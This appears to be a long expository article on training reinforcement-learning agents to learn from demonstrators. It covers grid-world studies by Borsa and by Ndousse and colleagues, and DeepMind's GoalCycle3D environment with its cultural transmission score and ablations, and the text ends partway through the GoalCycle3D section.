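# Environments that teach agents to learn socially from human demonstrators

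## How an agent can learn from a demonstrator in its world

Social learning means improving one's own behaviour by observing or interacting with others. People and many animals learn this way, and since 2017 researchers have built simulated environments where software agents can too. The agent shares its world with a demonstrator, whose behaviour it can observe. The demonstrator may be a script, a second trained agent or a person. The agent earns reward for doing its task and nothing for copying, so it can ignore the demonstrator. The experiments range from small grid worlds to language models that, in 2026, learned from a teacher in conversation. They bear on whether an agent that learns mostly by trial and error can keep drawing on what people know and want.

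### Trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define the policy as a function from the observation to a probability distribution, from which the agent draws its next action. In modern systems, a neural network computes this function. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains experience in episodes, which are separate runs of the task with a beginning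 and an end.

Suppose a cleaning robot starts work in a new office with three identical, unlabelled bins, one each for paper, food and everything else. The arrangement differs from office to office. The robot gains a point for a correct throw and loses one for a mistake, and an episode is one day in one office. The robot must explore to find the right bins, losing points for its mistakes, before it can exploit what it has found. If it tests one kind of waste at a time, it will make 1.5 wrong throws on average before it knows the whole arrangement. With twenty bins and twenty kinds of waste, the average rises to 95. Exploration gets harder when reward is rare or misleading. In these "hard exploration" problems, reinforcement learning easily settles on a mediocre strategy because any better one is many unrewarded steps away, according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without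 Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022).

The office is also partially observable, because the arrangement of the bins affects the reward but the robot cannot see it. Two offices may look the same but require different throws. A policy that depends only on the current image has to treat them the same way, which is why such tasks need memory, as *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains. The usual solution is a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, so its choice of action depends on both the present observation and a running summary of the episode so far.

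Now suppose a colleague who has worked in the office for years throws away a newspaper and then a banana skin. A robot that sees and remembers both throws knows what goes in each bin without having made a mistake, since only one bin remains for everything else.

### Recordings, inferred rewards and a colleague in the room

The robot's developers could use the colleague's knowledge in several ways. The most common is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert behaviour. The developers film or log experienced staff as they sort waste. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, they then adjust the network until it gives the recorded action for each recorded observation. The robot does well in offices like those in the recordings, but in an office with a different arrangement it puts paper where paper went in the recordings. Hussein, Elyan and colleagues (2017),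 in *Deep imitation learning for 3D navigation tasks*, name this as the method's main difficulty, and had their agent ask for further demonstrations in unfamiliar situations to reduce it. Small errors also compound, because each one takes the robot further from the recorded situations. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that a developer must choose the tasks, find and equip the experts, and collect the data before the agent can learn anything.

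Reward inference, which the literature calls inverse reinforcement learning, uses the same recordings to work out what the staff were trying to achieve. The robot's software looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible, then trains a policy to maximise it. If it concludes that the staff want each kind of waste in its own bin, the conclusion holds in every office, although the robot must still find out which bin is which. But "paper belongs in the left-hand bin" may fit the recordings just as well. Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method usually needs assumptions about the form of the reward before the problem becomes tractable, and that small errors in the inferred reward can grow when the agent plans with it. They add that both approaches nearly always require the expert's trajectories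 in the learner's own terms, as the states and actions the learner itself would have experienced. A robot that watches a colleague from across the room does not have those. (Assistance games, in which a person and a machine act together for a reward that only the person knows, develop the idea of reward inference in another direction.)

In these environments, the developers record no demonstrations. They train the robot by ordinary reinforcement learning in thousands of simulated offices, each arranged differently and each with a colleague who sorts waste. The robot gets points only for its own throws. Watching the colleague is one of many things it can do, and if watching leads to fewer mistakes, training reinforces it. The robot then has a habit that works in any office where somebody knows which waste goes in which bin. Ndousse and colleagues compare this to teaching someone to acquire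 skills from others, so that they can learn to fish, hunt or swim, rather than teaching them only to fish.

Unlike reward inference, this approach does not try to infer what people want from how they behave. The developers have already written the reward, so the colleague can show the robot how to earn points but cannot change what earns them. If the staff would rather the robot left half-read newspapers alone, watching them will not help unless the reward reflects that preference.

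### When watching pays

Borsa and colleagues set out formally the conditions under which reward alone favours watching a demonstrator. They divide the agent's observation into a part it can affect, s, and a part it cannot, u, which includes the demonstrator's position and movements. An agent that sees u can always ignore it, so the best policy with a demonstrator in view is at least as good as the best policy alone. It is better only if the demonstrator reveals useful information that the agent lacks. Let t be the arrangement of the bins. If some function g recovers the arrangement from the demonstrator's movements, so that t = g(u), then a robot that has seen enough of those movements can act as well as one that knew t from the start. If the bins carried labels, g would add nothing, and the network would need to learn to ignore the demonstrator.

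The Cultural General Intelligence Team prove that reinforcement learning cannot produce copying when the agent sees everything relevant, stores a separate value for every possible state, and receives rewards that the demonstrator's behaviour does not affect. The proof does not cover real agents, because they usually see only part of the world and because a neural network cannot store a separate value for every state of a rich environment. This second limit means that a demonstrator may be a useful guide even to facts the agent could in principle see. Even when a good policy would benefit from a demonstrator, training may fail to find that policy. Ndousse and colleagues report that in most circumstances standard agents did not learn socially at all.

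The robot must also translate the sight of another body moving into commands to its own, which psychologists call the correspondence problem. It never receives the colleague's actions as data, but in a predictable world it can infer them from their effects. Borsa and colleagues observe that this takes at least two successive views of the demonstrator, which is another reason the robot needs memory.

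Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton (2018) review the human evidence in *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* and conclude that people's ability to copy actions arises largely from general learning mechanisms. A large longitudinal study found no convincing sign that newborns imitate. In an experiment, adults practised moving the index finger while they watched a little finger move, and the reverse; afterwards their motor systems responded more strongly to the mismatched movement than to the matching one. The mechanism they favour is association between seeing and doing, which is different from learning by reward. Their review therefore makes it plausible that an agent can learn to imitate without a special module, but leaves open whether reward is enough.

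### Learning with fixed weights

A robot that has finished training can still learn where the bins are, because a neural network can learn in two ways. In-weights learning changes the network's weights slowly, over many episodes of training. In-context learning changes the network's memory within an episode or a conversation, while the weights stay fixed. Cook and colleagues liken in-weights learning to acquiring a skill and in-context learning to acquiring knowledge.

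*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the idea, which is older than its name, to work on "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and argues that suitable training can turn any sequence model into an online learner. In reinforcement learning, the idea dates from 2016, when two groups published it within weeks of each other. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) describe a slow algorithm that sets the weights of a recurrent network to encode a fast one. The network's activations store what the fast algorithm has learned about the current task.

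Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, provide the clearest demonstration. They trained a network on 20,000 short games, each with 100 pulls and two levers whose odds of giving a reward were newly drawn. They then froze the weights and gave the network 300 new games. It still worked out which lever was better in each one. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms for such problems, though more than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this case. (The published curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would look worse.) A version of the network that did not receive its last reward as an input performed at chance. The frozen weights evidently held a method for finding the better lever that worked only when the network received its rewards from the current game.

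The same account covers social learning if a colleague's movements replace the lever's payouts. The robot's weights hold the procedure of looking where the other person puts things and doing the same. Its memory holds the content, such as "paper on the left". The procedure does not depend on who supplies the content, so the robot can learn from a colleague it has never met. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen (2024) argues for using the term "in-context learning" this broadly, and treats the familiar case, in which a language model picks up a task from a few worked examples, as one part of a much larger range.

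How well the procedure generalizes has to be tested by experiment. Moeini and colleagues report that early agents of this type mainly handled tasks similar to those in training. One hypothesis is that they identified the most similar training task and acted as if they were in it. A robot that did this would succeed with a new colleague who moved like the previous ones but fail with one who paused to chat on the way to the bin.

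Training must also give the agent a reason to learn in context. If every simulated office had the same arrangement, the robot could store it in its weights and never watch anyone. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tests these two ways of learning separately. In training, a model saw eight labelled images and had to label a ninth, using either the examples or associations it had stored. It was then tested on unfamiliar classes with reshuffled labels, where only the examples help, and on familiar classes missing from the examples, where only stored associations help. Tests of social learning need to make the same distinction, because a robot that succeeds in an office from its training set may be relying on what it stored in training rather than on the colleague beside it.

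### What an agent misses when it learns alone

Learning from a demonstrator matters most for agents that learn mainly from their own experience, which David Silver and Richard Sutton expect to become the dominant kind. Language models begin with human text and imitation learners with human recordings, so both start from a human prior, meaning knowledge and preferences that come from people rather than from the agent's own trial and error. An agent that starts from nothing in a simulator has only its world and its reward. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, argue that a solitary learner's environment limits what it can achieve. They also note that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human data by playing against itself, rediscovered several patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of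 them for its own variations. But Go has a complete and exact definition of winning. In an office, a hospital or a household, only the people there know much of what counts as doing well, and an agent that has no human data and has never learned to watch people has no obvious way to find it out. Putting a demonstrator in its training world is one way to teach it to learn from watching people.

### What to ask of each experiment

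The experiments differ in their worlds, agents and demonstrators, but they can be compared by asking what the demonstrator knows that the agent does not, and whether the agent uses that knowledge, remembers it, notices when the demonstrator is wrong, and keeps watching as the agent improves.

A demonstrator can have information about the task that the agent lacks, or it can be more skilled. The teacher in the experiments of Borsa and colleagues had such privileged information, since it always knew where the goal was. The experts of Ndousse and colleagues had no privileged information but were better at the task. An agent could in principle catch up with such an expert through practice alone, and would then have less reason to watch it.

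An agent may score higher alongside a demonstrator because another actor's presence triggers a useful routine, whatever that actor does. To check whether agents used the demonstration itself, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, borrowed a method from research on animals. They gave each task two equally good solutions, had the demonstrator show one, and checked which one the agent chose. To test memory, they removed the demonstrator partway through the episode, since an agent that had only been following would then not know where to go.

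Demonstrators can also be wrong. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, observe that evidence in an agent's memory can go out of date when the world changes, so that a once-correct demonstration becomes misleading. If the office manager swaps two bins overnight and the colleague has not heard, a robot that copies the colleague will lose points. The robot can use its own reward to correct the mistake if its training included some demonstrators who were wrong. It is better to choose whom to copy, and when, according to how useful the copying is, which biologists and psychologists call selective social learning.

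Selectivity makes it more important to ask whether the agent will keep watching the demonstrator. A robot that can find the bins quickly by itself gains little from watching the colleague, so reward alone gives it no reason to continue. Borsa et al. considered this independence a success because they thought a learning agent should end up able to solve its tasks alone. But people who want to keep correcting an agent after it becomes competent also need it to keep watching them.

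## Grid-world agents that learned to follow experts

In 2017, Borsa and colleagues put a learner and a teacher together in simple grid mazes. The smallest maze had two rooms, and the goal lay in one of their eight corners, chosen at random for each episode. The teacher was an expert bot, a scripted demonstrator programmed with the solution from the start. It walked straight to the goal, reappeared at a random spot and walked there again, so the learner had several chances to see where it went. The learner earned reward only for doing the task itself. Its network had no separate part for modelling the teacher, which appeared only as part of the image the network received.

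The researchers trained the learner with and without the teacher, and with the goal either visible or hidden. When the learner could see the whole maze and the goal, the teacher made no difference to how well it did or how fast it learned. When the goal was hidden, the best a learner on its own could do was visit the corners as quickly as possible. A learner with a teacher was no better early in training, but then it began to use the teacher's movements and did better. The advantage persisted when the researchers added a third room and then a fourth. In the four-room maze, a learner on its own sometimes failed to find the hidden goal, while one that had practised with the teacher in the smaller mazes found it quickly almost from the start.

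In a harder version, the learner saw only a room-sized area centred on itself, so it had to keep the teacher in view to benefit from it. Here the teacher helped in the larger mazes even when the goal was not hidden, because the goal was often too far away to see. The learner looked for the teacher, got as close as it could and followed it to the goal. This worked without further training in a nine-room maze, with goals in places the learner had never seen.

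This kind of following needs little memory because the teacher's current position shows which way to go, and Borsa and colleagues report that agents learned from the teacher both with and without a recurrent network. Memory mattered more in two tasks with a pair of fruits that looked the same to the learner. In one, the teacher knew which fruit was which, but its rewards were the reverse of the learner's, so the fruit worth +1 to the teacher was worth −1 to the learner. A learner with memory learned to watch which fruit the teacher was heading for and take the other. Since copying the teacher would have led it to the wrong fruit, the learner must have been using the teacher as a source of information.

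In the other fruit task, neither the teacher nor the learner could tell the fruits apart, but the teacher was useful because it took the risk of choosing first. It picked a fruit at random and briefly changed colour, which showed whether the fruit was good (worth 1 point) or bad (−0.1). A learner with memory eventually stopped guessing. It waited for the teacher to choose, watched the colour and went straight to the good fruit. This task is an exception to the common summary of these experiments, that a teacher helped only when it visibly used information hidden from the learner. The summary is true of the mazes, if "hidden" includes goals that are out of view.

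The learner did not need the same body as the teacher. When the researchers let it move diagonally, which the teacher could not do, it used diagonal moves more than half the time. They also tested a four-legged learner in a physics simulator, with a rolling ball as the teacher. The learner found the goal much sooner with the teacher there, but in the end it did no better than one trained without a teacher.

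### Why a demonstration can leave no trace

The maze learners could reach a goal by wandering, so they had some rewards to connect with the teacher's movements. In many tasks, a beginner earns no reward for a very long time. In *Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization*, the first version of their 2021 paper, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) explain why an ordinary learner may learn nothing from even a perfect demonstration in such tasks.

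One example is a room with a locked door, where the only reward is for reaching a goal tile on the other side. An agent has to pick up a key, of which there are plenty, take it to the door and go through, after which the door closes again. An expert does this in front of a novice that has never seen the door open. The novice then wanders until the episode ends and never reaches the goal.

Suppose the novice learns by a policy-gradient method, the most common kind of reinforcement learning for agents like these. After an episode, training moves the network's weights θ in the direction

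∇J(θ) = Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here sₜ is what the agent saw at step t, aₜ is what it did, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability its policy gave that action. Rₜ is the total reward that came afterwards, discounted by γ as before. Each term in the sum makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The novice earned no reward at any step, so every Rₜ is zero, and so is the sum. The sight of the open door is one of the sₜ, but its term is also multiplied by zero. The episode therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and the novice learns nothing from the expert.

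Other standard methods, such as Q-learning, only postpone the problem. Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. It moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The estimates start as small random numbers, so moving one state's estimate towards the next state's teaches the network a little about which states follow which. But if the reward is always zero, all the estimates shrink towards zero. The network can then meet its objective by outputting zero for every input, including states with an open door, without representing the door at all.

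The argument applies to experience that brings no reward. If a novice occasionally reaches the goal, and does so more often after being near an expert, the sum above is no longer zero and training can reinforce staying near experts. The maze learners presumably came to follow their teacher this way. The difficulty is greatest in tasks that a beginner has almost no chance of completing by luck, which are also the tasks where a demonstration would be most valuable.

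### Predicting the next view

Ndousse and colleagues dealt with this by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective alongside reward. Some additional layers of the network take the agent's current view and action and produce a guess, ŝₜ₊₁, at what it will see next. Training then reduces

(1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|,

the average difference between the image the network predicted and the one that arrived. If the network predicts a closed door and the expert opens it, the prediction is wrong in those pixels. The error is above zero whatever the reward was, so it produces a gradient, and this gradient also changes the layers that the policy uses.

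The next view also includes the expert's next position, so to predict that view well, the network has to learn patterns in how experts move, such as turning towards goals.

The prediction loss does not reward the agent for following anyone. In the room with the locked door, the policy gradient stays zero until the novice first reaches the goal. The prediction loss is meant to give the network a useful representation of keys, doors and other agents by then, so that a few rewards are enough to teach it how to respond to them.

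### A world where mistakes are expensive

An earlier attempt had shown that adding experts to an environment is not enough to make novices learn from them. Ndousse describes it in *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), a post about the project's first months. Agents had to find a goal tile as often as possible in a grid cluttered with obstacles. Novices with two experts around them did no better than novices alone, averaged over five runs. The novices could solve the task without help, and they were rarely close enough to an expert to see much of what it did.

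The researchers therefore designed a new world, Goal Cycle, to penalize exploration and have agents meet experts often. It is a 13 by 13 grid with three identical goal tiles and some obstacles, whose positions change with every episode. An agent sees a 7 by 7 area near it. It has to visit the tiles repeatedly in a certain order, but it is not shown the order. It always earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches. After that, it earns 1 point for each correct tile and loses 1.5 points for each wrong one.

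From the first tile, an agent can go to either of the other two, so a blind guess earns ½ × 1 − ½ × 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. An agent that remembers the result can make up for this many times over by going round in the right order for the rest of the episode. A beginner cannot do that yet, so further tiles lose it points on average, and it learns to avoid them. The zero-gradient argument then applies to everything after the first tile. If the agent earns nothing more, Rₜ is zero at every later step, however many experts go round the tiles in front of it.

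An agent could learn the order by watching an expert instead of by trial and error, and Goal Cycle makes experts easy to recognise. Each agent has a running score c, which follows the rule cₜ₊₁ = 0.99cₜ + rₜ and resets to zero whenever the agent makes a mistake. Agents shift from red to blue as their score rises, so a blue agent has recently been getting the order right. Ndousse and colleagues took the idea from research on prestige, which finds that people prefer to learn from those who seem successful. Agents also see their own colour, so they can tell whether the last tile was correct.

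The experts were trained agents that, like the novices, had a limited view and began each episode without knowing the order. Because agents could not learn the task at the full penalty, the researchers started the experts on a low penalty and raised it in stages. In one run, the agent trained for about 82,000 episodes with a penalty of 0.5 before it rose to 1.

To test whether the penalty was what made experts worth watching, the researchers trained some agents without the penalty in a world that still had experts. A blind guess now gained half a point on average, and the agents learned to solve the task on their own. When the researchers later moved these agents to a world with four goals, the agents did about as badly as the three-goal experts, which suggests that they had learned the same solitary routine.

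A penalty can also lead an agent to avoid the task. In *ColorGrid* (2025), a test environment whose agents use a similar network, a leader knows which of three colours of block currently earns points and a follower does not. The two share whatever either earns. When the right colour was worth 1 point and the others −1, picking up blocks at random would lose a third of a point per block on average, and the follower learned to avoid all blocks and ignore the leader. When the right colour was worth 4 points, the follower picked up everything. It often chose the right colour only when that colour was worth 2 points, so that random picking broke even. Even then, a simple hand-written rule of going for the last colour the leader had collected did much better.

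These followers had no auxiliary loss, and the comparison uses a single run of each. In a version of ColorGrid where both agents knew the right colour, raising the penalty gradually and adding a loss for predicting that colour increased their joint score from −1.0 to 48.8. But when the colour was hidden from the follower, it still stopped collecting blocks once the penalty began to rise. An agent can therefore fail to discover that watching is worthwhile, even when the environment rewards it.

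### How many learners succeeded

Ndousse and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times, from different random starting points. All five agents that had the prediction loss but trained alone learned to touch one tile and stop, for a return of 1. All five that trained with two experts but no auxiliary loss did the same. Of the five that had both the experts and the prediction loss, four eventually scored higher than the experts.

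A novice can beat its teachers here because it gets information from them without losing points. An expert has to guess which tile comes second, and often guesses wrong and loses 1.5 points. A novice that follows the expert already knows which tile to avoid. The colour-changing teacher in the fruit task was useful for the same reason.

Each run either reached roughly the experts' level or failed completely, so the researchers published every run separately and gave no confidence intervals. Four successes in five runs against none in five is a clear difference, but five runs are too few to estimate how often the method would fail in general.

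They also tried a different auxiliary loss, in which the network had to reproduce its current view rather than predict the next one. This helped too, but less than prediction did. Reproducing a view requires the network to represent where everything is, including the experts, but not where anything is going, so the difference suggests that anticipating the experts' movements was useful in itself.

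The published paper is inconsistent about which agents produced the four successful runs. The caption to its learning curves attributes them to the agents that reproduced the current view, while the text attributes them to those that predicted the next one. The text is almost certainly right. The caption in the paper's first version names the prediction agents, and the published appendix uses the label "reconstruction" for agents that it describes as predicting the next view, so the published caption seems to have the same labeling error.

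Novices that trained with imperfect experts still did better than agents that trained alone, but only one of the five surpassed its experts. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, found that the prediction loss made no difference in a much larger world.

### New worlds and new experts

Ndousse and colleagues tested whether the successful agents had learned a general habit of following experts, which should work in unfamiliar worlds with unfamiliar experts. They froze the agents' weights, so that any learning had to happen in context, and moved the agents to other worlds.

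The first was Goal Cycle with four goals. Three goals can form only two cycles, but four can form six, so a guess at the second tile is right one time in three. Agents that had trained alone did poorly. The three-goal experts did even worse, with large negative scores, because they kept visiting tiles in the wrong order. The agents that had learned to follow experts did well by following the new experts around the cycle.

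Four Rooms is less like the training world. It is a larger, 17 by 17 grid, with walls that most agents had probably never encountered and a single goal in one of sixteen corners. The reward for reaching the goal starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero over the episode. The three-goal experts did moderately well here, but the social learners, which had a Four Rooms expert to follow, did better. In a third test, a 19 by 19 maze, the researchers added two agents that moved at random alongside the experts. The social learners still did better than the agents they were compared with, so they were not just following whatever moved.

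Ndousse and colleagues also tested imitation learning. They recorded experts in the three-goal world and used behaviour cloning to train a network of similar design. They report that the cloned agents generalized poorly and failed in the new worlds. The cloned network learned from the experts' own observations and actions, which the social learners never had. But those recordings showed how to solve a three-goal world, and the experts had little need to follow anyone while they did it. The social learners, in contrast, could do well in training by following the experts, whatever the experts were doing.

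The first version's figures for the four-goal world and Four Rooms average the best three of five runs, so they describe agents that had learned to use experts rather than a typical result of training. The figures also don't show how much the agents understood. *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* points out that "follow a blue agent" is a much simpler policy than working out the order of the tiles and may earn just as much reward. In an earlier experiment described in the post, a novice became a very reliable follower even though the researchers had hidden the goal tiles from it, but it never reached the experts' level.

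A simple rule that works with strangers in unfamiliar places is still valuable for an agent meant to learn from people. But every expert in these tests had the same goal as the novice. A rule like "follow a blue agent" would mislead the novice if the successful agent nearby were doing a different task.

### When the experts leave

An agent that succeeds by following a teacher may do nothing when the teacher is absent. Borsa and colleagues saw this when they removed the teacher from their mazes. The learner went to a goal if it could see one. Otherwise it stayed in its starting room and waited for the teacher. It had followed the teacher through the same maze many times, but had never needed to remember the way.

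They fixed this by gradually hiding the teacher from the learner. They hid it a quarter of the time at first, half the time after 250,000 steps, then three quarters of the time, and finally all the time. By the end, the learner could solve the maze alone.

Ndousse and colleagues tracked how the same problem developed by regularly testing one of their successful agents alone with three goals and among experts with four. Early in training, the agent did well alone and badly with four goals. It had apparently learned the three-goal task for itself, which none of the agents trained without experts managed. After about 500,000 episodes, it did well with four goals because it was following the experts, but it had got worse alone, where it hardly explored.

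The reward explains the change. As long as experts were always present, the agent lost less reward by following them than by guessing, and forgetting how to explore did not reduce its reward. When it was alone, avoiding the tiles was safe because mistakes were penalized.

The researchers resumed training from the agent's state at about 500,000 episodes, changing the mixture to 75% of episodes alone and 25% with experts. This agent could still solve the three-goal task alone and learned to use experts in the four-goal world. It also did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

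That last comparison needs some care, because the agents that had only trained alone were the ones stuck at a return of 1. The experts had also learned the task alone, but with a penalty that rose gradually, so agents could get past the obstacle with either experts around or an easier start. The evidence for the mixture itself also comes from a single agent.

Even so, the mixture seems better than gradual withdrawal for keeping an agent open to guidance. Borsa and colleagues' learner no longer saw its teacher in the last stage of training, so that stage gave it no reason to keep watching. The agent trained on the mixture kept meeting experts and still used them when it faced a task it had not mastered. It is harder to tell from its scores whether it also watched them in the three-goal world, where it could manage by itself.

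How much an agent still benefits after an expert leaves may also depend on what it learned while the expert was there. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, studied this in a simpler grid, where learners had an expert for ten episodes and then spent ten alone. They built the copying in, so the learners did not have to discover it. One group of learners had a bias towards moves that brought them closer to the expert. Some of this group learned only how much reward to expect from each move. After the expert left, they did worse than learners that had never had one, because their estimates were unreliable off the expert's path. Others in this group also learned where each move led, which let them plan, and they kept improving after the expert left.

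This fits the idea behind the prediction loss, that an agent gets more from an expert if it is also learning how the world works. But in the same simulations, learners without a model of the world also kept up their performance by raising their estimate of any move they saw the expert make. This left them with some misleading estimates when the researchers swapped the rewards.

In Ndousse and colleagues' solo episodes, the expert was absent from the start, so the agent had to rely on what it had stored in its weights over many earlier episodes. Later researchers hid the demonstrator partway through an episode, a technique called expert dropout, to make agents remember a demonstration they had just seen.

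## GoalCycle3D: the environment and training recipe

The grid-world agents could follow an expert, but none learned to watch one, remember what it did and repeat it later in the same episode. Bhoopchand and 17 colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents that did. They first described these agents in 2022, in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, and published a revised version in the journal *Nature Communications* in 2023. They use the term cultural transmission to mean that an agent acquires a behaviour from a demonstrator and keeps it after the demonstrator has gone.

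### Spheres in a hidden order

GoalCycle3D adapts the Goal Cycle task of Ndousse and colleagues to a three-dimensional world with simulated physics. Coloured goal spheres stand on a square of bumpy ground, 16 to 37 metres on a side. Software generates the ground and scatters obstacles over it, and a player has to walk around some and jump over others. The positions of the spheres and the order in which a player should visit them change every episode.

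An agent senses its surroundings through simulated LIDAR, a set of 196 rays cast in all directions. Each ray returns the type and distance of the first object it hits, plus the colour if the object is a sphere. The agent can walk, turn, jump and crouch. An episode lasts 1,800 steps.

As in Goal Cycle, the agent cannot see the correct order, and a player earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters, whichever it is, and for each correct sphere after that. A wrong sphere loses the player 1 point, compared with 1.5 in Goal Cycle. After a mistake, the player continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. Returning directly to the sphere it just left earns nothing.

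Players may go round the cycle in either direction, so two of the (n − 1)! possible cycles through n spheres are correct, counting each direction separately. A player that picks an order at random has a 2/(n − 1)! chance of being right, which is 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five. With three spheres every order would be correct, so the researchers always used at least four. In their short summary of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, they call the order impossible to guess, which is too strong for the four-sphere game.

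With five spheres, the third is the hardest to guess. After the first sphere, two of the other four are correct because both are its neighbours in the cycle. Choosing one of them fixes the direction, so only one of the three remaining spheres is correct next, and then one of two. The chance of guessing the whole cycle is therefore ½ × ⅓ × ½, or 1 in 12. A blind guess breaks even on average at the second sphere and loses a third of a point at the third, so a beginner loses points by exploring, as in Goal Cycle.

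The demonstrator is a scripted expert bot that receives the correct order and uses standard path-finding software to move between spheres. In a flat world 32 metres wide with five spheres, it scored 23.5 on average, or nearly five times round the cycle. When the researchers made it skip one sphere, its average fell to 12.6, so an agent needs to copy the whole cycle to do well.

### Why the order has to be hidden

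The researchers' proof that reward cannot teach an agent to copy assumes three conditions: the agent sees everything that affects its reward, which here includes the order; the expert does not affect that reward; and the agent is "tabular", with a separate table entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

Split the state into two parts: w, everything about the world that bears on the agent's reward, and e, what the expert is doing. The agent's future reward depends only on w and on its own actions. The true values therefore satisfy

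Q(w, e₁, a) = Q(w, e₂, a)

for any two things, e₁ and e₂, that the expert might be doing. If the red sphere comes next, going to the red sphere is the best action whether the expert is heading for it or for the blue one. The table also has a separate entry for each state, so the agent never has to judge one state by its resemblance to another, and the expert's movements are no use as a clue to which states are alike. Reward then gives the agent no reason to copy.

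In GoalCycle3D, the expert still has no effect on the agent's rewards, but the other two conditions no longer hold. The agent can't see the order, so two episodes may look the same to it except that the expert turns towards the red sphere in one and the blue sphere in the other. The agent can tell from that difference which sphere will earn a point.

The agent also uses a neural network instead of a table, and it will never encounter most of the possible states. Bhoopchand and colleagues estimate that a 32-metre world with five spheres and about six obstacles has at least 9 × 10²² possible layouts, while training would use at most 2,500 of them. The network has to treat many states alike, and following the expert works in all of them.

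### The cultural transmission score

The researchers measure what an agent gets from an expert with a cultural transmission score, or CT score. It compares the agent's results in three versions of the same task. The expert is there for the whole episode in the first, leaves halfway through in the second and never appears in the third. If the agent's scores in these are A_full, A_half and A_solo, and the expert's own score is E, then

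CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

The first term is the agent's gain when the expert stays, and the second is its gain when the expert leaves halfway. Dividing by E makes worlds of different sizes comparable, since players reach fewer spheres in a larger world. The main tests use tasks the agent has not seen before, with a recording of a human player as the demonstrator.

The scores below are invented to show how the measure behaves. Suppose the expert scores 20, about what the bot earned with four spheres in a 32-metre world.

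| Agent | Full | Half | Solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows less well, remembers well | 18 | 16 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves the task alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Avoids the spheres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20 = 0.75 for the first agent and ½ × 16/20 + ½ × 14/20 = 0.75 for the second. But the agents differ in the ability the researchers wanted to produce. When the expert leaves halfway, the first agent earns nothing more. The second scores 18 when the expert stays for the full episode, so it probably earned about 9 of its 16 points before the expert left and about 7 on its own. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the researchers acknowledge that the CT score does not separate such cases well, so they tested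 memory separately.

A CT score of zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from an agent that doesn't need the expert or from one that can't do the task at all. Ye and colleagues later got CT scores close to zero from agents that did nearly as well as their expert. Interpreting a CT score therefore requires the agent's ordinary score as well.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The researchers call their recipe MEDAL-ADR, after its ingredients: memory, an expert, dropout, an attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. To check that each ingredient was necessary, they trained versions with one missing. They tested the first four without automatic domain randomisation, in a 20-metre world with five spheres and hardly any obstacles, and trained each version with ten random seeds.

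Removing the expert left an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, because dropout and the attention loss have no purpose without an expert. This agent learned to avoid the spheres and scored zero. It didn't collect the free point for the first sphere, which the solitary agents in Goal Cycle had learned to do. The comparison shows that the task is very hard for this learning method alone, but it removes the expert, dropout and the attention loss together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each.

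The agent's memory is a recurrent network with 512 units. When the researchers replaced it with a network of the same size that kept no information between steps, the agent again scored zero. An agent needs memory to repeat a demonstration, but this one did not even learn to follow the expert, which agents without memory had done in the mazes of Borsa and colleagues. One possible reason is that the expert disappears from view whenever it is inside a sphere, because LIDAR rays stop at the first object they hit. An agent without memory then cannot tell where the expert went.

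#### Predicting where the expert is

The attention loss is an auxiliary loss that makes the network keep track of the expert. During training, a few extra layers take the contents of the agent's memory and its current action, and estimate the expert's position relative to the agent. Training reduces

|x − x̂| + |y − ŷ| + |z − ẑ|,

where x, y and z are the true coordinates and x̂, ŷ and ẑ are the estimates. The true coordinates come from an extra sensor whose readings never enter the agent's network, so the trained agent can do without it. While the expert is hidden, the loss is zero.

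Ndousse and colleagues had their agents predict the entire next view, while the DeepMind loss covers only the expert's current position. The DeepMind researchers also tried having the network predict the expert's position several steps ahead or recall it from several steps earlier, but using the current position worked best. They did not try the next step, because so little changes between two steps of a detailed 3D simulation. Giving the loss more weight made agents better at learning from the expert.

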